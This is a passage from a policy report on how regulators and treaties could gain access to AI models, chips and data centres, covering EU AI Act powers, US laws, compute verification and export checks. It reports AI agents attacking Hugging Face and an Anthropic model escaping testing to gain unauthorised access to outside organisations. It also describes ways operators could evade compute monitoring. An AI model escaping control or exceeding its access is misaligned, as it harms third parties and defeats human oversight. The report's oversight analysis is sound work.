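The Commission can order an evaluation to check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the answers to its requests under Article 91 are insufficient. It can also order one to investigate systemic risks that a model poses to the EU as a whole, particularly after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. The panel can adopt an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

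The Commission can investigate a systemic risk without suspecting that the company has broken a rule. In this respect the power resembles complementary access on a nuclear site. However, the Commission must give its reasons when it asks for access, and it can investigate on this ground only models in the most advanced group.

### What an access decision can cover

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which is the channel that software developers use to send a model questions, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted more detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under Article 2 of this regulation, an access decision can cover:

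- the model's source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

On paper, this access is at least as deep as the access Anthropic gave METR's team in October, and a company cannot choose which parts to offer. The decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses, because a company could otherwise make an evaluation useless by limiting examiners to a few tests a day.

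The Commission may also require the company to turn off any logging that would record what the examiners do, because a company that could read the test questions might train the model to pass them. But logs are also a security measure that lets the company check afterwards what the examiners copied. The regulation therefore allows logging to be turned off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. A state that receives OPCW or IAEA inspectors can send escorts to watch them work, so on this point the EU rule is tougher on the inspected party than either treaty.

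An access decision concerns a particular model, so the Commission has to know that the model exists. It could use Article 91 to ask a company for a list of its models, but the company would write the list, which raises the completeness problem again. Three civil society groups complain in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much compute a company has used.

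Employees could fill part of this gap. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Who examines the model, and how secrets are protected

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. The company may object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment.

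When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could be difficult to apply, because the organisations with the most experience of examining advanced models gained it through agreements with the companies that develop them. METR, for example, has a team inside Anthropic and has used OpenAI's models free of charge. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict reading would leave the Commission with few experienced candidates.

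The arms control treaties protect secrets through managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see. The EU's AI Act instead requires the company to show examiners whatever the evaluation needs, and restricts what they may do with it. Experts must keep the information confidential and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to do so. If the Commission later brings a case against the company, it may disclose business secrets from its file only under strict conditions, and only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted documents.

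The company's remaining protection is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The company could argue in court that the Commission does not need the weights if it can answer its question by querying the model. But once someone has copied the weights, a fine or dismissal cannot undo the damage. An examiner who works on the company's computers creates less risk than one who takes a copy to Brussels, and the regulation allows either arrangement.

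### What follows refusal

A company that fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. If an initial review of the evidence suggests that the company has broken the Act, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. These measures do not give an examiner access to the model.

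The main weakness is that a rich company could choose to pay the fine rather than give access. Article 101 contains no daily penalty, whereas in competition cases the Commission can add one of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. The threat of having its model withdrawn from a market of some 450 million people would probably put more pressure on the company, but the Commission cannot stop it from leaving the EU to avoid giving access.

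### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. The Commission also asked about copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

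Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction, the provider "shall supply the information requested".

OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions about their agents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk reports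 that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not yet demanded access to either company's models. The implementing regulation lets it do so before opening a formal investigation. If it finds the companies' answers insufficient, it will have met the first ground for an evaluation.

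Voluntary access has been faster so far. METR published its findings about the Hugging Face attack in August, while the Commission was still reading letters about it in December. The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, which had no powers when the attack took place and was questioning dozens of other companies. It also asked about matters that OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation, such as its safeguards.

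The Commission may also have too few staff. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request. Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The EU plans to pay for more evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, but aims to have it ready only by 2027, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Until then, the Commission would probably need outside experts to examine a model's weights thoroughly.

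### Models that stay inside the company

The incidents raised a question that the Act's drafters had left unclear, which is whether the law covers a model that a company uses only internally. Such use is the closest equivalent in AI to a state's undeclared activity.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not apply. It covers companies that place models on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape during development as putting the agent into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026),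 which summarises a Euronews report.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

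Several parts of the Act support the broad reading. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before release. Virkkunen said in July that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, so at least some of their duties must begin while a model is still internal. According to Stanciuc, unnamed people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

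Article 55 applies only to providers of models that the Act covers. A company that never intends to sell a model can therefore argue that the model falls outside the Act, however dangerous its development may be. The preamble supports this argument, since it says the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission might answer that a model which writes the code for a company's products is essential to them.

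The two readings may lead to different results for the two OpenAI models in the attack. Stan describes GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship. If it was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for testing before release should not cover it, and the Commission would not need the comparison with a virus. But most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, for which the narrow reading seems closer to the text. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, which suggests the company thought the Act might apply, although it may only have been cautious.

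Only the EU's courts can settle the question. Even if they agree with the Commission, its reading allows enforcement only after a model has escaped and done harm, so a company could still keep an equally dangerous model that had not escaped out of the Commission's reach. Nuclear inspectors would be in a similar position if they could ask about a secret plant only after it had leaked.

### Can the Commission enter a company's offices?

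For general-purpose AI models, Articles 91 and 92 do not give the Commission the power to enter premises. The implementing regulation mentions access to hosting infrastructure, but this probably means a technical connection, because an implementing regulation cannot create a right of entry that the Act does not contain.

AI systems are the products that companies build on models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI builds on its own models. Under a 2026 amendment, the AI Office may now conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" for many systems of this kind, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It can use powers from the EU's general law on product safety, including unannounced visits and entry to business premises.

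| Area of EU law | Can officials enter premises? | What they can examine |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models (AI Act, Articles 91 and 92) | No express power | Documents, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure |
| AI systems built on the provider's own model (AI Act, Article 75a) | Yes | The product and the evidence of whether it complies |
| Competition (Regulation 1/2003) | Yes, and private homes with a court's permission | Business records; officials can also seal rooms and question staff |
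| Very large online platforms (Digital Services Act) | Yes | Business records, databases and algorithms, with explanations from staff |

The Commission can thus search a company's offices for evidence of a price-fixing cartel, but has no express power to search them for evidence that the company has concealed a dangerous model. To find a concealed model, examiners would want to see the records of the company's computers and talk to its engineers, and a surprise visit is useful for both. The drafters may have thought entry unnecessary because examiners can study a model from anywhere, but they can do so only if they know the model exists.

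An inspection of a product such as ChatGPT might reveal evidence of an unreleased model. It is unclear how far officials could pursue that evidence, since their task would be to check the product.

The Commission's officials can enter buildings only in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States, where a visit would need American consent. The Commission has partly avoided this problem by making access to models a condition of selling them in Europe, and a company can give that access from California.

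### The external evaluators in the EU's code

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties, or they can comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

Besides running their own tests, signatories promise to have independent, qualified outsiders evaluate their most advanced models for each systemic risk. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, it should also give independent evaluators free access for further study.

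Under the code, a regulator expects the outside testing that companies previously allowed as a favour, and the Commission asked about external evaluation in its first requests. But the company still picks the evaluators and agrees terms with them, and they have no right to demand access. If a company refuses them access, they can complain to the AI Office, which can decide whether to use its powers under Article 92.

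### South Korea, China and two American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. If the science ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, Article 40 lets it demand documents or send officials into a company's offices to examine its records. The EU has no such right of entry for models. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which would be negligible for a large AI company, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

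In China, Article 19 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires companies to cooperate with government inspections. They must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and must give officials technical support. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures therefore don't cover a purely internal model, much as the EU's Act doesn't on the narrow reading. The Chinese authorities do have other ways to get information from a company.

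California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes almost the opposite approach to the EU. It gives officials no right to test a model or enter a building, but it clearly covers models that companies use internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

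New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both American laws rely mainly on declarations by the companies, though California's also protects employees who report dangers. Neither law allows a state official who doubts a company's summary to demand to run the model.

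No government has yet combined California's legal coverage of internal models, the EU's depth of access and South Korea's right of entry. One that did would have something close to a domestic challenge inspection.

### American subpoenas and lawsuits

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's access power, and its authorities have instead used older laws not written for AI. *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Bot Mutiny says the demands went out on 14 October and sought documents on safety incidents.

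The law lets the FTC use these demands to require documents, physical objects, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand. The law has no exemption for research, so the FTC can ask about an internal model without first settling the kind of dispute that has slowed the Commission. But it has to connect its questions to unfair or deceptive business practices. That connection may be difficult to make if the model has harmed no customer and the company has made no misleading statement about it.

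Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose records. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

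If these cases go ahead, each side can demand evidence from the other during "discovery". California's rules allow a party to request documents, question witnesses under oath and enter the other side's property to inspect or test things there. A judge could therefore order OpenAI to let the state's experts examine the systems involved. In principle, this would be deeper access than the Commission has yet demanded from anyone.

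However, discovery is a poor substitute for inspection. Someone must first have grounds to sue, which usually means harm has already occurred. The judge limits requests to matters relevant to the case and can order the parties to keep the results secret. The process can take years, and if OpenAI settles, the public may never learn what the experts would have found.

### The six questions applied

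| Question | EU access to general-purpose AI models | FTC demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | The European Commission | The FTC |
| On what ground? | Insufficient information to assess compliance, or a systemic risk | Possible unfair or deceptive practices |
| To what? | The model, including its code, weights and hosting infrastructure; internal models are in dispute | Documents, objects, written answers and testimony |
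| How soon? | By the deadline in the Commission's decision | By the deadline in the demand, unless the company contests it |
| What may be withheld? | Access that the evaluation does not need | Legally privileged material, and anything the FTC or a court agrees to exclude |
| What follows refusal? | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can also restrict the model's sale | A court order, with penalties for disobeying it |

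The EU's power is easier to enforce than either treaty right, because a company that refuses the Commission faces a fine that courts can enforce against its property in Europe. When a state turns inspectors away, other states can only put pressure on it, and a permanent member of the Security Council may protect it.

That strength depends on the inspected party being a company with business to lose in Europe. The AI Act also excludes systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission has no right to examine them or ask about them, even in EU member states. A government that trained a model for its army in its own data centre would also have no European sales to protect.

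## Inspecting chips and data centres

Even a government training a model for its army needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a large supply of electricity. This makes compute the part of AI that most resembles a site under an arms control treaty. In their University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider compute easier to control than AI's other main inputs, data and algorithms, because it is physical. A data centre is much harder to move abroad than an algorithm, which can be carried on a memory stick.

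Few companies can supply the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory used with them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Iraq could secretly produce its own uranium before 1991, but Koopmanschap and Barten think chip factories are too large and complex for any government to make leading AI chips in secret today.

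In other ways, chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. They leave no radioactive particles for a swab to pick up. An inspector can see that a chip is there but cannot tell by looking at it what it is computing or whether it did prohibited work last month.

### How large the site would be

Suppose an agreement restricts training runs of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The number of chips needed for such a run depends on their speed and on how long the developer is willing to wait.

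1. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, but achieves only 40% of that in practice, completes 4 × 10^14 a second. This is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.
3. Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 29,000 chips.
4. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need about 41 megawatts (MW).

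The H100 itself draws 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The example doubles this to allow for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would reduce the total to 29 MW.

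The next table adds a longer run and a hypothetical newer chip that is two and a half times as fast and needs 2 kilowatts.

| Chip and length of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Example chip, 100 days | 29,000 | 41 MW |
| Example chip, 300 days | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| Newer chip, 100 days | 11,600 | 23 MW |
| Newer chip, 300 days | 3,900 | 8 MW |

A developer can do the same work at a site a fifth of the size by using better chips and running them for longer. The longer run makes the site less conspicuous but uses the same total electricity, about 97 gigawatt-hours for the example chips.

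A developer could also split the work across ten data centres, each with 2,900 of the example chips and needing only about 4 MW. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do it with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, inspectors will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

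### Counting chips and tracing cables

At a declared data centre, inspectors would start by checking the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes a low-tech method. The operator registers the owner, location and identifier of every chip, and inspectors compare a random sample with the register. Between visits, cameras watch the racks and inspectors monitor the doors, much as American inspectors did at the factory gate at Votkinsk. This stops an operator from removing chips after the count, or borrowing them from another site to reach the registered number.

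Sampling the register can reveal missing chips but not unregistered ones. To find those, inspectors would also have to walk along every row and open racks that the operator says are empty or hold ordinary computers.

Inspectors would then look at how the chips are connected. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, a full update is two terabytes, whereas a page of text is a few kilobytes. An agreement could therefore require the chips to be divided into small groups, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips. At one gigabit a second, a full update would take almost four and a half hours to leave a group, but the group could still answer users' questions in text.

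Inspectors could check these limits by examining cables and network equipment, without seeing any code, which makes the method attractive to governments with secrets to protect. However, the limits would hamper legitimate work with images and video, which needs faster links. They would also need regular review, because developers might find ways to compress the updates or exchange them less often.

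### Power records and chip-hours

Power meters let inspectors check the operator's statements. If the operator says half the chips were switched off in March, but the site drew its full 41 MW all month, the statement is false.

Meters are less useful for telling one kind of work from another. Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as ordinary use, for example by running it 20% slower. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once, recording the pattern of power use during an approved task, and checking later that the pattern has not changed.

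Inspectors can use the operator's logs and the meters to do "compute accounting", which resembles the material balance at a nuclear plant. The 29,000 chips in the example provide about 70 million chip-hours in 100 days. Suppose inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time. The remaining 3.5 million chip-hours are enough for 5 × 10^24 operations. An operator who used every unexplained hour for a secret run would need 20 such periods, or about five and a half years, to reach 10^26 operations. Under a limit of 10^24, the same gap could hide five prohibited runs in the first 100 days.

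### Checking what the chips computed

To confirm those chip-hours, inspectors have to know whether the logs are true. The leading proposal is to repeat a small part of the logged work:

1. During the run, the operator records the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. It gives the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" to each, a short string calculated from the file. The string does not reveal the file, but anyone who sees the file later can confirm that it is the same one.
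2. After the operator has handed over the commitments, the inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of each stretch, repeats the work and compares the result with the next snapshot.
4. The computer reports only whether they match.

If 5% of the stretches are false, repeating 60 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false stretch. Repeating 1% of the example run over another 100 days would take only about 290 chips.

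The method has technical weaknesses. Chips do not always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors must tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide something in them. An operator might also design code and data to pass the test while serving another purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for such tricks among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

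The operator would also have to let the computer load its model weights, which a rival government would have strong reasons to steal. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Each party could submit secret data or secret tests, and both would see only the results. Besides checking logs, inspectors could use the centre to test a model for dangerous abilities, for instance, without taking a copy or revealing the test.

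Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A treaty alone would not give both parties reason to trust a data centre. Both would have to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. They would also have to agree on a location, knowing that the host country might one day seize the building.

### Hardware built for verification

Special hardware could collect evidence continuously, so that inspectors would not have to rely on logs the operator wrote. It could go in three places:

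- **Inside the AI chip.** Some chips, including the H100, already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run agreed code on private data without showing it to each other. It is unclear whether these features would withstand an attack by a government with the chip in its hands.
- **In the network.** A device that both sides have examined could intercept the data passing between chips and make commitments to it, for checking later in the neutral data centre.
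- **Around the chip or server.** A small secure processor could sit beside the AI chip in a sealed box, monitoring its work or restricting it. If anyone opened the box, it would destroy the chip. Researchers call devices of this kind "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees".

Each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the device, as with the information barriers used on warheads. Harack and colleagues think this is a reason to use equipment outside the AI chip. Nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, but a network device can use simpler chips that the parties could make together in an older factory.

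Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chip might need as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop the sealed box, and another year to produce it in quantity and fit it to existing chips. The longer estimate seems safer for a device that must withstand attack by a major government, because testing it is a large part of the work. New features inside the AI chips would take longer still, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and data centres would have to replace their old ones.

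### What inspectors could use now

| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Under a year | Governments must admit inspectors |
| Monitoring of doors and perimeters | Under two years | The same, but continuously |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | Restricts some legitimate work |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation needed | Depends on what staff know and dare to say |
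| Re-running logged work | Needs more research and a trusted data centre | The operator must expose code and weights |
| Network devices and sealed boxes | Several months to three years | Neither side trusts the other's device |
| New security features in AI chips | Several years | Redesign, and replacement of old chips |

The three reports seem to disagree about how soon states could verify rules on AI. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements very soon if they had to, although most of the methods they discuss are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

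Much of the difference comes from how much access they assume. Harack and colleagues plan for governments that use AI for military and intelligence work and will not let inspectors see it. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to enter the data centre, read the code and order the operator to switch off the power needs few new devices. Governments that refuse this access will have to wait until the verification hardware is ready.

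Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, so that a later inspection would expose less.

### Finding undeclared data centres

None of these checks helps with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Satellites are the most obvious way to look for one, because other countries can use them without the host country's permission.

AI chips produce a lot of heat, so cooling equipment is the best clue to an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with the size of the site, measured in H100-equivalent chips.

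| Site | What it looks like from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machines on an unusually small building | Usually |
| 1,000 chips, 1 MW | Air-cooled machines like those on a hospital or supermarket | Rarely |
| 100 chips, 0.1 MW | A 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost never |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single study of a program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found all the sites above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than the program. They still think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

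The 41 MW site in the example would therefore be hard to miss unless its owner disguised it. The 8 MW site with newer chips might escape notice, and so might ten sites of 4 MW each. Some people have suggested a state could put its data centres under water. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train leading models.

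Electricity records might reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above, because data centres draw steady power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, however. A steady 10 MW load is a reason for an inspector to look more closely, while a 0.1 MW load could belong to any of millions of medium-sized businesses. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the company's records.

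MIRI's draft treaty suggests that inspecting a building in person should be straightforward once its power use looks suspicious. This requires the state to honour a right of access, which North Korea did not do at Yongbyon.

### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. They think data centres will be too easy to hide unless they are very large, perhaps with more than 50,000 chips. Customs declarations, sales contracts and company accounts can show who bought the chips, whatever the size of the data centre they went to.

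These records already cover most of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for just 15% of the total, but it searched only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they could carry out about 34 such training runs at once.

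Smugglers also falsify records. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If these matched the example chips, 8,000 could complete the 10^26 run in about a year.

If inspectors recorded every new chip at the factory and tracked it to a declared data centre, a cheating state's only undeclared chips would be those it had hidden before joining the agreement. The hardest task would then be checking the state's first declaration, as it was for the IAEA in North Korea and South Africa.

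Staff may know about a secret site that is undetectable from outside. Whistleblowers can report a site of any size, but a smaller site has fewer employees who might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effect depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A programme would also have to protect people from their own government, which is much harder than protecting them from an employer.

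### End-use checks on exported chips

The United States already claims access to AI chips in other countries. It restricts exports of advanced chips, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask to visit a foreign buyer before or after a sale to check that the chips are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as promised. American officials have no right to enter a building abroad, so these "end-use checks" need the consent of the buyer and the local government.

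However, a government that refuses checks can hurt its own companies. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to place the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List, which usually cuts off most of the supply. That December, BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after checks had gone ahead, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List. Russia was already under heavy sanctions, so it had less to lose than China by refusing checks.

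The system is thinly staffed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible. Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year rose by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. American authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The authorities can do this without anyone's consent, but the trackers follow the package and cannot show what anyone does with the chips.

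Checks are weakest in China, the main target of the controls. The United States now allows some sales of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence conditions remain difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are there.

The validated end-user programme for data centres, which BIS launched in 2024, comes closer to consent in advance. BIS vets a data centre's owner once, and suppliers can then ship to the data centre without a licence for each order. Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight* quotes BIS's promise to vet applicants rigorously and require safeguards. Applicants must agree to on-site reviews by American officials, and an owner who turned them away would risk losing its approved status. It is unclear how many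 data centres, if any, have joined.

### Checking a chip's location from afar

Congress is close to requiring a further check through the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where their advanced chips are. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts several methods, including on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, and "ping-based" location checks.

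In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

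Pinging would fail if someone extracted a chip's key and used it in another machine. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply, so someone has to go and look. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up leads. It finds the cost feasible but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

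In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has since begun to act without waiting for the law. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that it will require overseas "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS.

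A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed for that step, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law. It had not done so by early December, and its wording could still change.

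### The six questions applied

| Question | End-use check | Location check under the July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access? | BIS | The US Commerce Department, through the exporter |
| On what ground? | The buyer has received, or wants to receive, controlled American goods | None needed; it is a condition of export |
| To what? | The goods, and the place where they should be | The chip's location |
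| How soon? | When the local government agrees; penalties can begin after 60 days | Periodically, or within seconds for a ping |
| What may be withheld? | Anything the buyer and its government do not agree to show | What the chip is computing |
| What follows refusal? | The Unverified List, then the Entity List | Probably the loss of further supplies |

Buyers accept these checks because they want more American chips, so they have less reason to agree if they can get chips elsewhere. BIS does not have this leverage over a data centre that uses only chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Other governments also cannot use these checks to ask how many chips the United States has in its own data centres.

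## Proposed international agreements on AI and the access they would give

Only a treaty could let other governments check both American and Chinese data centres. Researchers have designed several such agreements, but no government has adopted any of them. The designs differ most in who could send inspectors to a site that a state has not declared.

### A challenge inspection that needs a majority

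*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the most detailed proposal. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The treaty would stop states from developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. MIRI offers the text as an illustration, and the numbers in it are guesses.

The draft would mostly give access to declared sites. Each state would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it has declared. A new International Superintelligence Agency could keep inspectors there continuously. If the agency decided that it could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, whereas the IAEA cannot shut down a plant in this way.

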